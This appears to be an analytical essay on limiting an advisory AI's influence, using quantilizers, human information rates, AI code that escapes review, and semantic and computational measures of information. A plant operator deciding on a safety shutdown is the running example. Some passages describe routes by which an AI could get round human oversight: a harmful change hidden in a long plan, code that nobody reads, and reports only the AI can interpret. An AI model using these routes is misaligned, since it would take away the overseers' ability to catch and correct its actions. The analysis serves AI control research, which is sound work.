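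Another approach replaces uniformly random answers with a better baseline. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which ranks actions by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions of human demonstrators. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer picks any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Setting q to 2⁻ᵏ gives the factor 2ᵏ again. In three simulated tasks, Carey found that quantilizers did better than agents that maximized a flawed score, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations in only one.

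At the plant, the base distribution could be the answers of experienced engineers. If they would say "yes" to one such request in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 1/8 would say "yes" to at most one in 125. This is a far better guarantee than counting answers gives, provided the engineers' own rate is acceptable. The operator would still override the shutdown after nine in ten "yes" answers.

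## Human reading and decision speed as a limit on influence

Quantilizers and short lists of answers restrict what an AI can output. The reader's slowness might also limit the AI's influence. People take in and act on only a few bits per second, so an AI that acts only through people is limited to their pace, however fast it computes.

The data processing inequality makes this argument quite strong. Suppose a person's deliberate actions carry at most 10 bits per second, and an AI affects the world only through those actions. The world can then carry at most 10 bits per second of information about the AI's choices, however clever the AI is.

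Better equipment might not raise this limit either. Elon Musk has said his brain-implant company, Neuralink, exists to solve a "bandwidth problem" between people and AI. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the speed limit on conscious thought. Machines don't have this limit, so StarCraft tournaments, which are played at high speed, let programs compete against people only if the programs act no faster than a human can. An AI that can only give advice would have a similar handicap.

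### How researchers measured human speed

Zheng and Meister counted how many different things a person can do in a given time. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. With 5 characters per word and 1 bit per character, that comes to

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

Meister explained the rate of about 10 bits per second to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, with the example of a typist who could produce about 1,000 (roughly 2¹⁰) different strings of letters in the next second. The force of each keystroke doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the rate as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can eliminate per second.

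Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people process information slowly, because the rate is also low when they are only memorizing. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's Cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so this person took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Memory contests give similar rates. One champion studied binary digits for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them, or about 5 bits per second. Another memorized the order of a deck of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second.

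The main published criticism is that these tasks leave out the unconscious control of movement. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski objected that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for this unconscious control, which they think carries most of a person's information. This hardly affects the argument about advice, which people follow deliberately. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the case was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

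Other experiments suggest that the rate isn't constant. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and estimated a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits per second. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, point out that earlier evidence for a constant rate came from simple choices between separate options. In the tracking tasks they analyzed, the part of the rate that reflects error correction rose with difficulty.

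Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that speech carries an average of 39 bits per second across 17 languages. They recorded 170 people reading short texts aloud, cut out the pauses, counted syllables per second, and multiplied by the average information per syllable, which they estimated from written texts. A syllable carries 4.8 bits in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese, but languages with more information per syllable tend to be spoken more slowly, so the languages differed less in bits per second than in syllables per second.

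*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies of silent reading, with 18,573 participants. Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, and most fall between 175 and 300. People can search a text for a particular word much faster, but an earlier review cited in the paper found that reading above 1,000 words per minute is impossible without a severe loss of understanding.

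Converting words to bits requires an estimate of the entropy of English. Shannon made one by having people guess a text character by character. Most characters are easy to guess from the ones before, so the average is only about 1 bit. At 5 characters per word, 238 words per minute is then

238 × 5 × 1 / 60 ≈ 20 bits per second

or 24 if the spaces count too. Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading. Their source is a 1998 review that put the normal speed at about 300 words per minute, a figure Brysbaert considers too high.

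The conversion is rough because the entropy depends on how much of the text the reader can use to predict the rest. Shannon thought the average entropy leveled off after about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found structure over much longer distances, and with enough context the next character is sometimes almost certain.

| Activity | What the figure counts | Bits per second |
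|---|---|---|
| Perceptual decisions (Wu and colleagues) | Uncertainty a person can resolve in choosing a response | 3–4 |
| Memorizing binary digits (Zheng and Meister) | Digits correctly recalled later | 5 |
| Typing (Zheng and Meister) | Characters produced, at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Silent reading (from Brysbaert's average) | Characters read, at 1 bit each | 20–24 |
| Reading aloud (Coupé and colleagues) | Syllables, predicted only from the previous syllable in the same word | 39 |

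These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Coupé and colleagues ignore context beyond the word, which makes speech look less predictable than it is to a listener. Zheng and Meister assume 1 bit per character and 160 words per minute, and get 13 bits per second for listening. The reading figure includes text that the reader doesn't remember or act on. For advice, 10 bits per second is a reasonable round number, and the argument would be much the same at 5 or 50.

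### One bit can be enough

At 10 bits per second, a person processes 6,000 bits in ten minutes. That is enough to single out one of 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ options, a number with 1,807 digits, so the 2ᵏ inequality with k = 6,000 sets no useful limit on influence.

A grave decision may need only one bit, which takes a tenth of a second to read at 10 bits per second, or about a third of a second at the rate Wu and colleagues found. Slowing the reader down further would do little to limit the AI's influence. If the plant operator could take in only one bit per hour, the AI could still approve an override every hour.

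The rates are also averages over ordinary text, and a single word can convey information much faster. The operator who thought approval very unlikely gets ten bits from "Approve" in the quarter of a second it takes to read.

Human speed limits repeated steering. Suppose a plant has 100 valves with 1,024 positions each, and the best settings change every second. A full set of positions takes 1,000 bits. An AI wired to the valves could reset them all every second. An AI that dictated the positions to an operator at 10 bits per second would need 100 seconds for one set, and by then the settings would be out of date. To keep up, it would have to give coarse instructions such as "reduce the pressure".

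Coarse instructions can still do a lot if capable machinery carries them out. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralyzed person could control a robotic exoskeleton by voice at a few bits per second, with commands as short as "Siri: sip beer", because the robot would work out the movements. By the same reasoning, a few bits from an AI could have large effects if its reader controls powerful equipment.

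The limit also applies to each person separately, so an AI that advises a million people, each acting on 10 bits per second, has a combined limit of 10 million bits per second.

### Output that nobody reads

The data processing inequality holds only if the reader's actions are the AI's sole path to the world. Code that people run without reading is another path. When a developer runs a program an AI wrote, the decision to run it carries at most one bit, but what the computer does next can depend on every line. The limit of 10 bits per second applies to people's decisions, but they can pass on a file of any size with a few keystrokes.

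*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked staff to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added to the product. By the end, the company labeled about 90 percent of these changes as written by AI.

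The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by at least one human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. By a rough calculation, about nine times as many changes as before got no human review.

The share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. This fits the idea that careful attention was the scarce resource. People didn't read carefully any faster when there was more code, and the company didn't hold the code back until they had time to read it.

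There was no obvious drop in quality. By the end of the study, reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) had risen to 1.4 times their previous level per developer, but total changes per developer had risen to 1.8 times, so the share of changes that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but warn that counting reverts misses many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The company may also have used AI for safer changes.

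The revert figures are weaker evidence about influence than the review figures. A low revert rate suggests that most of the unread code worked well enough to keep, but it doesn't show that anyone would have noticed a change that did what was requested and also did something else.

Academic publishing may be heading the same way. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that one author with AI can produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a review cycle, and expects that AI will eventually both write and review papers. Human reading speed would then no longer limit how many papers get reviewed. Kostakos is making a prediction, but the company in He and colleagues' study had already gone a long way in that direction with code.

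Plans can bypass the limit in the same way. Suppose an AI writes a 300-page maintenance plan for the plant, about 90,000 words. Reading it at 238 words per minute would take more than six hours. A manager might instead spend two and a half minutes on a two-page summary and sign the plan. If the plan raises the alarm temperature on page 212, the technicians will probably set the alarm that way, even though the manager never decided on the change.

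Better presentation could help the manager take in more. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for dividing work between people and AI agents, suggests that a good diagram or dashboard can deliver information orders of magnitude faster than a written summary. That seems too optimistic if it refers to what people take in, since Zheng and Meister's highest figure for recognizing objects is 50 bits per second. A diagram also leaves things out, and if the same AI draws it, it also chooses what to leave out.

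### Time to check and correct

Human reading speed slows down a harmful project that depends on many instructions. If the project needed a thousand separate instructions, each a page of 300 words, one person would need about 21 hours just to read them. In that time they could compare the early results with the AI's predictions, ask a colleague, or stop. The delay helps if the early steps have visible effects that people can undo, but not if the first instruction does the damage.

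He et al. found signs of this delay where people still reviewed the code. After the company set its target, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than comparable changes to get from the first human review to acceptance. Such delays give companies a reason to skip human review, and late in the study the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

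Whether people can correct a mistake also depends on the kind of action. Developers can often undo a bad code change, but not the harm it has already done. A plant operator who wrongly overrides a safety shutdown may be unable to correct the mistake. If the equipment could safely wait, the plant could delay every override for ten minutes while a second engineer checked the sensor. That would give people far more time to catch a mistake than the quarter of a second it takes to read "Approve".

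## Logical content: Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure

Bit counts and reading speeds don't depend on what an answer asserts. A report that a sensor is faulty can take as long to read as a report that a clock is slow, and if an AI sends the two equally often, they have the same bit count. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed a way to measure the assertion itself. They thought that people who used Shannon's theory often drew conclusions about meaning that it didn't support.

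Bar-Hillel and Carnap proposed that a sentence gives information by ruling out ways the world might have been. The more possibilities it rules out, the more it asserts and the less likely it is to be true. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) traces this link to the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who held that a hypothesis with a smaller logical probability gives more information.

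### From possible states to numbers

The theory starts with a simple language that has names for a fixed number of things and a fixed number of properties that each thing either has or lacks. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's example is a census of three people, a, b and c, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. This gives six yes-or-no facts. A **state-description** settles all six, for instance by stating that a is a young man, b a young woman and c an old woman. There are 2⁶ = 64 state-descriptions.

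The content of a sentence is the set of states it excludes. "a is female" excludes 32 of the 64 states. "a is male and young, and b is female and young" leaves open only the four possibilities for c, so it excludes 60. The weakest sentence that asserts something excludes one state. A sentence's content includes the content of every sentence it logically implies.

To turn these sets into amounts, Carnap and Bar-Hillel gave each state a positive logical probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The logical probability of a sentence s, written m(s), is the total for the states in which s is true. They also required m to treat all individuals alike, all basic properties alike, and each basic property the same as its opposite. A sentence ascribing one basic property to one thing, such as "a is female", therefore has a logical probability of 1/2 because of these requirements, not because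 of any observed frequency.

They then defined two measures:

cont(s) = 1 − m(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ m(s)

Suppose a language for the plant covers only two independent facts, A (the sensor is faulty) and B (the control-room clock is slow). There are four possible states, each with a logical probability of 1/4.

| Sentence | States excluded | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 2 |
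| A | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A or B | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.415 |

When the states are equally likely, cont is the fraction of states that a sentence excludes, and inf is the number of times the sentence halves the set of possible states. Both measures are zero for a logical truth, which excludes no states, and at their maximum for a contradiction, which excludes them all.

### When the amounts add up

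The cont value of two sentences taken together is the sum of their separate values if no state is excluded by both. "A or B" excludes only the state in which neither fact holds, and "A or not B" excludes only the state in which the clock is slow and the sensor works. Each has a cont value of 0.25, and together they are equivalent to A, which has a cont value of 0.5. But A and B both exclude the state in which neither holds, so adding their cont values counts that state twice and gives 1 instead of 0.75.

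The inf values of two sentences s and t add up to the inf value of "s and t" if the sentences are inductively independent, which means that m(s and t) = m(s) × m(t). For example, A and B each have one bit, and "A and B" has two. "A or B" and "A or not B" are not independent. They have 0.415 bits each, which adds up to 0.83, but their conjunction is equivalent to A, which has one bit.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel found that their intuitions sometimes favored one measure and sometimes the other. If a reader learns a series of independent facts, cont assigns them 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, though a fact doesn't seem less informative because it came later. Inf assigns each fact one bit. However, it also seems that two sentences together shouldn't give more information than the sum of what each gives alone, and inf breaks this rule. Suppose a thing may be any of 64 kinds. One sentence says it is among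 the first 32 kinds, and another says it is either the first kind or one of the last 31. Each sentence has one bit, but together they identify the exact kind, which is six bits. A limit of one bit of inf per answer would therefore let two answers convey six bits.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that people use "amount of information" for at least two different concepts. *On The Theory of Semantic Information and Communication for Logical Inference* (2024) calls the existence of two measures a long-standing issue in the field.

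Both measures also have a relative version, which subtracts what the reader already knows. If the reader knows s and then learns t,

cont(t/s) = cont(s and t) − cont(s)

inf(t/s) = inf(s and t) − inf(s) = −log₂ [m(s and t)/m(s)]

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) gives an example from the logician Johan van Benthem. A waiter brings a soda and an espresso to a table for two and asks who ordered the soda. Once one customer claims it, the waiter can hand over the espresso without asking. If each customer might have ordered either drink, there are four possible states. The order excludes the two in which both customers chose the same drink, so the waiter starts with one bit. The customer's reply adds a second bit by excluding one of the remaining two states. Telling the waiter that the other customer ordered the espresso would then add nothing.

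Measured by cont, the same reply adds 0.25 for the waiter but 0.5 for someone who hadn't seen the order. The relative cont of a sentence is the logical probability of what the reader already knew, multiplied by the probability, given that knowledge, that the sentence is false. It therefore tends to shrink as a reader's knowledge grows, even if the next sentence is just as hard to predict. Relative inf doesn't have this problem, so it seems better for comparing how much information an answer gives different readers.

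### Logical probability and the frequency of messages

The formula for inf has the same form as Shannon's surprisal but uses a different probability. Shannon's p is how often a source sends a message, while Carnap and Bar-Hillel's m is a weighted share of the possible states in which the sentence is true. *A Theory of Semantic Communication* (2022) points out that the message's statistical probability is irrelevant in their theory. If an AI answers "The sensor is faulty" 99 times in 100, the answer has a surprisal of about 0.01 bits. If it gives that answer once in 1,000 times, the surprisal is about 10 bits. The answer's inf is one bit in both cases.

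The measure also separates content from wording. "The sensor is faulty" and a fifty-word paragraph that asserts exactly the same thing exclude the same states, so they have equal cont and equal inf. Semantic entropy also groups paraphrases, as do engineers who merge synonymous messages to save bandwidth, but it still depends on how often the model expresses each meaning.

Frequencies can enter Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory as part of what the reader knows. If most past readings of a thermometer were "cold", another "cold" reading carries less information than a "warm" one. These are frequencies of the weather, not of anyone's reports about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap regarded logical probability as an estimate of statistical frequency.

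Carnap and Bar-Hillel also averaged inf over a set of possible outcomes. The formula is the same as Shannon's entropy, with logical probabilities in place of frequencies. In their example, a person may be bright, average or dull, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so learning the person's category would give 1.5 bits on average. An intelligence test with three possible results gives only 0.25 bits on average. Half the time the test gives the middle result, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

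The theory covers only declarative sentences. Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought this restriction was probably not serious, because one can replace any other signal with a sentence reporting that someone transmitted it. For the plant's one-word reply "Approve", the replacement would be "The AI transmitted 'Approve'". This sentence describes the message correctly but leaves out the permission the operator acts on.

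### A receiver who knows all of logic

Carnap and Bar-Hillel left the question of what an actual person gets out of a message to a future theory of "pragmatic information", meaning the information that a sender intends or a receiver obtains. (Weinberger uses the term more narrowly, for an effect on decisions.) In their view, even Weaver's semantic problem, whether the receiver's interpretation matches the sender's intention, belonged to pragmatics.

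Bar-Hillel and Carnap suggested that their theory describes pragmatic information for an "ideal" receiver, one that has a perfect memory, knows all of logic and mathematics, and immediately draws every consequence of what it learns. Its only knowledge of the world is a stated set of sentences. One of their theorems implies that, for a receiver who already knows that the sensor is faulty, "The clock is slow" adds exactly as much cont as "If the sensor is faulty, the clock is slow". The ideal receiver infers the first sentence from the second and what it already knows.

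Bar-Hillel and Carnap compared their ideal receiver to the ideal gas of physics, a useful fiction. The comparison works fairly well for knowledge, since relative inf gives a standard against which a forgetful or illogical reader falls short. It works less well for conduct. Ideal gas theory gives a first estimate of a real gas's pressure, but the ideal receiver has knowledge without goals or choices to make, so their theory can't give a first estimate of what an operator will do.

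### The choice of language and prior

The same answer can have very different amounts of content in different languages, even when the sensor and the operator are the same. In the two-fact language above, "The sensor is faulty" has one bit of content. Suppose an engineer instead uses a language whose basic properties are "drifts" and "sticks", and calls a sensor faulty if it does either. The sentence then has the form "A or B" and has 0.415 bits. A rule that limited the AI to half a bit of content per answer would block the sentence in the first language and allow it in the second. If the language distinguishes ten independent faults, the sentence excludes only one of 1,024 combinations and has 0.0014 bits, while "The sensor is working" has 10 bits.

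Carnap and Bar-Hillel recognized that some languages suit their users better than others. In their example, a New Yorker divides temperatures into warm (above 75°F), temperate and cold (below 40°F). After moving to San Francisco, where nearly every day is temperate by that standard, the New Yorker would benefit from redrawing the lines at 60°F and 50°F. The new lines make weather reports more informative, but nobody has a comparable procedure for finding the right vocabulary for everything an AI might be asked.

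The results also depend on how m distributes probability over the states. Carnap and Bar-Hillel considered two main options. One gives every state-description the same probability. The other gives the same probability to every structure-description, which specifies how many things are of each kind but not which ones. In the census, "a and b are both male" has 2 bits under the first option and 1.74 under the second.

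The gap can be much larger. Four alarms, each either false or real, have 16 possible states but only five possible totals of false alarms, from none to four. If the states are equally likely, "all four alarms are false" has a probability of 1/16, which gives 4 bits. If the totals are equally likely, it has a probability of 1/5, which gives 2.3 bits. For 1,023 alarms, the claim that all are false has 1,023 bits under the first assumption and 10 bits under the second.

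The two options differ in whether the operator can learn from experience. If all states are equally likely, then after three false alarms the fourth still has a 1/2 chance of being false. If the totals are equally likely, the chance rises to 4/5. Because the first option ignores experience, Carnap and Bar-Hillel considered it unsuitable for ordinary scientific reasoning, but they found it useful where experience matters little. Logic alone doesn't settle the choice. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making* (Saz and Fekri, 2026) lists several later systems for assigning these probabilities and warns that the choice affects every conclusion drawn from them.

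Applying the measure to ordinary language is harder still. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are infinitely many possible states if they have to cover everything that English can express. Carnap and Bar-Hillel avoided the problem by keeping their language small. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka later extended the theory to languages that can express relations between things, such as "is to the left of", but the number of states then grows extremely fast. In Saz and Fekri's traffic application, the formulas contain whole numbers with billions of digits, so their program ranks messages by comparing a few small numbers instead.

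### The sensor and the clock

Even if everyone agreed on a language and a prior, the measure would not track influence. "The sensor is faulty" and "The control-room clock is slow" each exclude half the states, and so have a cont of 0.5 and an inf of one bit. But the first sentence raises the probability that the operator overrides the safety shutdown from 1/1024 to 0.9, while the second presumably leaves it at 1/1024.

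The tie follows from Carnap and Bar-Hillel's conditions, which require m to treat all basic properties alike, so a fault that bears on a shutdown can't count for more than a slow clock. Subtracting what the operator already knows doesn't help much. If the operator's records show that one alarm in ten comes from a faulty sensor, the first sentence has 3.3 bits relative to those records, but so does any trivial sentence with a one-in-ten chance of being true.

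More content doesn't mean more influence, either. An AI that lists twenty independent trivial facts about the control room conveys 20 bits of inf, and the operator may ignore all of them. "The sensor or its wiring is faulty" has only 0.415 bits if the two faults are basic and independent, which is less than "The sensor is faulty" has. But the operator might override the shutdown just as readily after hearing it, since either fault could explain a false alarm.

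Saz and Fekri address part of this problem by grouping the possible states according to the action each one requires. They argue that evidence is valuable only to the extent that it helps the receiver make decisions. In their traffic simulator, cars must choose whether to stop, slow down, drive normally or go fast. A server picks observations of nearby cars and pedestrians to send to each car, favoring those that best determine whether the conditions for each action are met. In the best setup, one chosen observation raised the share of decisions that matched those of a fully informed car from 86.9 to 98.4 percent, while five observations picked at random raised it to only 95.2 percent. The gains were smaller when the server could pass on only what other cars had already seen.

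At the plant, the same approach would put all states with a faulty sensor in one group and all states with a working sensor in another. The sentence about the clock would then have no content relevant to the decision, as it should. But the simulated cars follow fixed traffic rules, so the rule that applies determines what a car does, while the operator has no such rule. Whether "The sensor is faulty" leads to an override depends partly on how much the operator trusts the AI, and neither the possible states of the plant nor their logical probabilities include that trust.

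## Answers the reader could have worked out alone

Suppose the plant's technicians record every test and repair in a log. The entries together imply that the sensor is faulty, but nobody has drawn that conclusion. The operator asks the AI, which knows only what is in the log, and it answers "The sensor is faulty." Relative to the log, both cont and inf are zero, because the answer rules out only states that the log already ruled out. The operator may still override the shutdown because of the answer.

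The same problem affects every valid proof and calculation. One can rewrite any valid argument as the sentence "If the premises are true, the conclusion is true." This is a logical truth, so it excludes no states and has no content. Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" (de Araújo, 2014, *A quantitative approach to semantic informativity*). In *Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014), the computer scientist Samson Abramsky raises the same problem for computers. A program and its input already imply the output, so it is unclear what anyone gains by running it. An eminent physicist once asked Abramsky how computing could increase information when, under Shannon's theory, it can't, and Abramsky could not give a convincing answer.

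Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result. In a reply quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they allowed that such truths might carry a lot of information for some people in what they called a psychological sense. They didn't say how to measure this kind of information.

### What a deduction adds

Hintikka tried to measure the information a reader gains from deduction with logic alone, by distinguishing surface information from depth information. In his theory, a sentence allows some descriptions of the world and excludes others, and each description covers the relations among a limited number of things. Some descriptions contain a contradiction that appears only when one considers more things together. Surface information counts these as possible until someone exposes the contradiction, while depth information excludes them from the start. Suppose a reader's premises leave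 eight descriptions that look equally possible, and a proof shows that four are contradictory. The reader gains roughly one bit of surface information but no depth information, because those four were never possible.

De Araújo objects that the measure is impractical because no procedure can compute it in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Hintikka's attempt technically heroic but unsuccessful, partly because it still assigns zero information to many useful deductions. In a language that can only ascribe properties to things, such as the small ones Carnap and Bar-Hillel used, no description contains a hidden contradiction, so surface and depth information are equal however long a proof takes to find.

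Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi proposed a different account in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009), which covers even the logic of "and", "or" and "not". They argued that deduction is informative because it takes a lot of computation. Thirty yes-or-no facts have about a billion combinations to check, and most computer scientists believe that no method avoids this kind of growth for all problems.

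D'Agostino and Floridi measure the difficulty of an inference by the temporary assumptions it requires, which they call virtual information. Suppose an operator reads in the log that either the sensor or its cable is faulty, and that the cable is fine. The operator can conclude that the sensor is faulty without assuming anything else. Now suppose the operator reads that either the sensor or the cable is faulty, and that the alarm is false if either one is. To conclude that the alarm is false, the operator has to assume something that isn't in the log, such as that the sensor is faulty, and then consider the alternative. Harder problems need assumptions within assumptions. If a reader can handle only a fixed number of levels, the work grows at a manageable rate with the length of the problem, but the reader can't reach some valid conclusions.

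Abramsky thinks that pointing to the work a computation takes begs the question, since one first has to explain what that work achieves. *Two Puzzles About Computation* suggests that it turns implicit knowledge into explicit knowledge. For example, someone who knows only the expression 83 × 97 has a rule for finding a number, and computing gives them the number itself, 8,051. This seems right, but it doesn't provide a measure, and Abramsky presents the problem as unsolved.

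### A theorem about lattices

In November 2026, Anthropic published mathematical results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist future quantum computers. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models for the research. The most prominent result was a quantum algorithm for attacking some of the mathematical problems this encryption relies on. The definitions of those problems were already public, so Carnap and Bar-Hillel's ideal receiver, who knows all of mathematics, would have learned nothing from the result.

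Actual cryptographers did learn something from the new attack. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of experts called the Cryptography Incident Review Group judged that scaling up the current US standards would increase their security against quantum computers much more slowly than experts had believed. Against the standards as they are now, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The panel advised organizations to continue moving to the new encryption and to choose the highest security level each application can support. It also urged the US standards agency, NIST, to prioritize standardizing systems with more diverse designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient. On December 3, NIST (2026) published its own statement on what recent research implies for cryptographic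 security.

The theorem caused only part of this response. Readers also learned that an AI had found an attack specialists had missed. That is a fact about the world with its own logical content, and it may have made further attacks seem more likely.

The four papers came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so readers could rely on the proofs without following them. They still had to check that the formal statements were equivalent to every published claim, because a formally correct proof doesn't establish this (Number 10, *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026).

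An earlier case affected conduct more directly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK's designers had known of the attack since June and withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack was made public. HAWK had been open to public scrutiny since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. The weakness followed from the published design, but the designers withdrew HAWK only after someone had derived it.

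### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on what a reader is able to compute. The reader wants to predict something, Y, such as the state of the sensor. The set V contains all the prediction methods available to the reader. Each method f takes a message x, or no message, and gives a probability for each possible value of Y. The penalty for a prediction is the surprisal of the true value under those probabilities. The usable information in the message is the amount by which it lowers the best average penalty:

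I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve without the message, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest with it. Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore the message, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

Encryption shows the difference between the two. Suppose the sensor is faulty half the time, and the AI writes a page-long technical report that establishes whether it is faulty. The AI then encrypts the report with RSA, which lets anyone encrypt a message with a public key but lets only the holder of the private key decrypt it easily. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the private key and read the report. The operator can't, so the best guess is still 50 percent, with a penalty of 1 bit. With the unencrypted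 report, the operator can identify the sensor's state nine times in ten, and the best average penalty falls to 0.47 bits.

| Reader | Bits from the encrypted report | Bits from the plain report |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing power | 1 | 1 |
| The operator, without the private key | about 0 | 0.53 |

Decrypting the report creates about half a bit of usable information for the operator, even though it adds no Shannon information. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which says that processing a message can't increase the information it carries about something else. The inequality assumes a reader with unlimited abilities, whose V contains every method. That V includes decrypting the report and then applying any prediction method to the result, so having someone else decrypt it can't help. Decryption helps the operator because the operator's V includes predicting the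 sensor's state from the decrypted report but not decrypting the report.

If a reader can assign any probabilities to Y without a message, the usable information they get from the message is at most its Shannon mutual information with Y.

Usable information also depends on the direction of the computation. Multiplying 83 by 97 is easy, but finding the two factors of 8,051 takes longer, and for numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody has a practical method on an ordinary computer. Xu and colleagues note that modern cryptography assumes such one-way functions exist. An AI that could find the factors would give its reader an answer that is hard to find but easy to check by multiplying.

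An AI can influence its reader without a private source of facts. If it can compute more than the reader, it can create usable information from documents the reader already has. Cutting it off from new data is therefore not enough to limit its influence, because it could still tell the operator what the log implies.

But usable information measures prediction, and it depends on the choice of Y. A report on the control-room clock could have a full bit of usable information about the clock and none about the sensor. The measure also assumes that the operator uses the best method in V, but an operator in a hurry may use a worse one.

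### Epiplexity

In January 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, proposed a measure that doesn't require choosing a Y. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can learn from data.

To define it, they consider every program that runs within a time limit T and assigns probabilities to possible data. A program's total cost is its own length in bits plus the average surprisal of the data under its probabilities. The best program P* has the lowest total cost:

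|P*| + average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

The first term, the length of the program, is the epiplexity. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable for this observer.

One example of this split is the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. If a secure generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines all of it. To an observer who doesn't have the seed and can't search for it, the output looks like a million coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if such generators exist, the output has close to the maximum time-bounded entropy (what this observer can't predict) and almost no epiplexity (what this observer can learn).

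Simple rules can also produce a lot to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, and moving shapes such as "gliders" emerge, although they aren't written into the rules. An observer with unlimited computing time could run the rules, but one with less time does better by learning the shapes and how they move. The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues note that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although the total Shannon information is the same in either order.

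In practice, epiplexity is estimated by training a neural network on the data. The network's prediction error falls as it learns, and a simple estimate adds up how far the error was above its final level during training.

Epiplexity distinguishes learnable structure from noise, which neither surprisal nor usable information does. But it suits a different purpose from limiting an AI's influence. Finzi and colleagues apply it to whole datasets and state that it doesn't depend on whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. A thick manual on clock repair could have high epiplexity and no effect on the operator. The word "Approve" has almost no epiplexity, because it contains little that a reader could learn and reuse, but it can lead to an override.

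### When a message looks random

Weinberger directly links computing power to pragmatic information, the change a message makes to the probabilities that govern a decision. If the reader knows they can't interpret a message, those probabilities stay the same, so its pragmatic information is zero however long or complex it is.

Weinberger shows that one machine may find a message random while another can interpret it completely. A finite-state machine, the weakest kind considered, has a fixed amount of memory. The strongest, a Turing machine, can use as much memory as it needs. Consider the digits you get by writing out the whole numbers in order:

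1234567891011121314…

In the long run, every digit appears equally often, as does every block of digits of a given length. A finite-state machine that bets on the next digit can't do better in the long run than it would with random digits, but a Turing machine can keep count and predict every digit. By Weinberger's formula, the finite-state machine extracts nothing, while the Turing machine extracts log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per digit.

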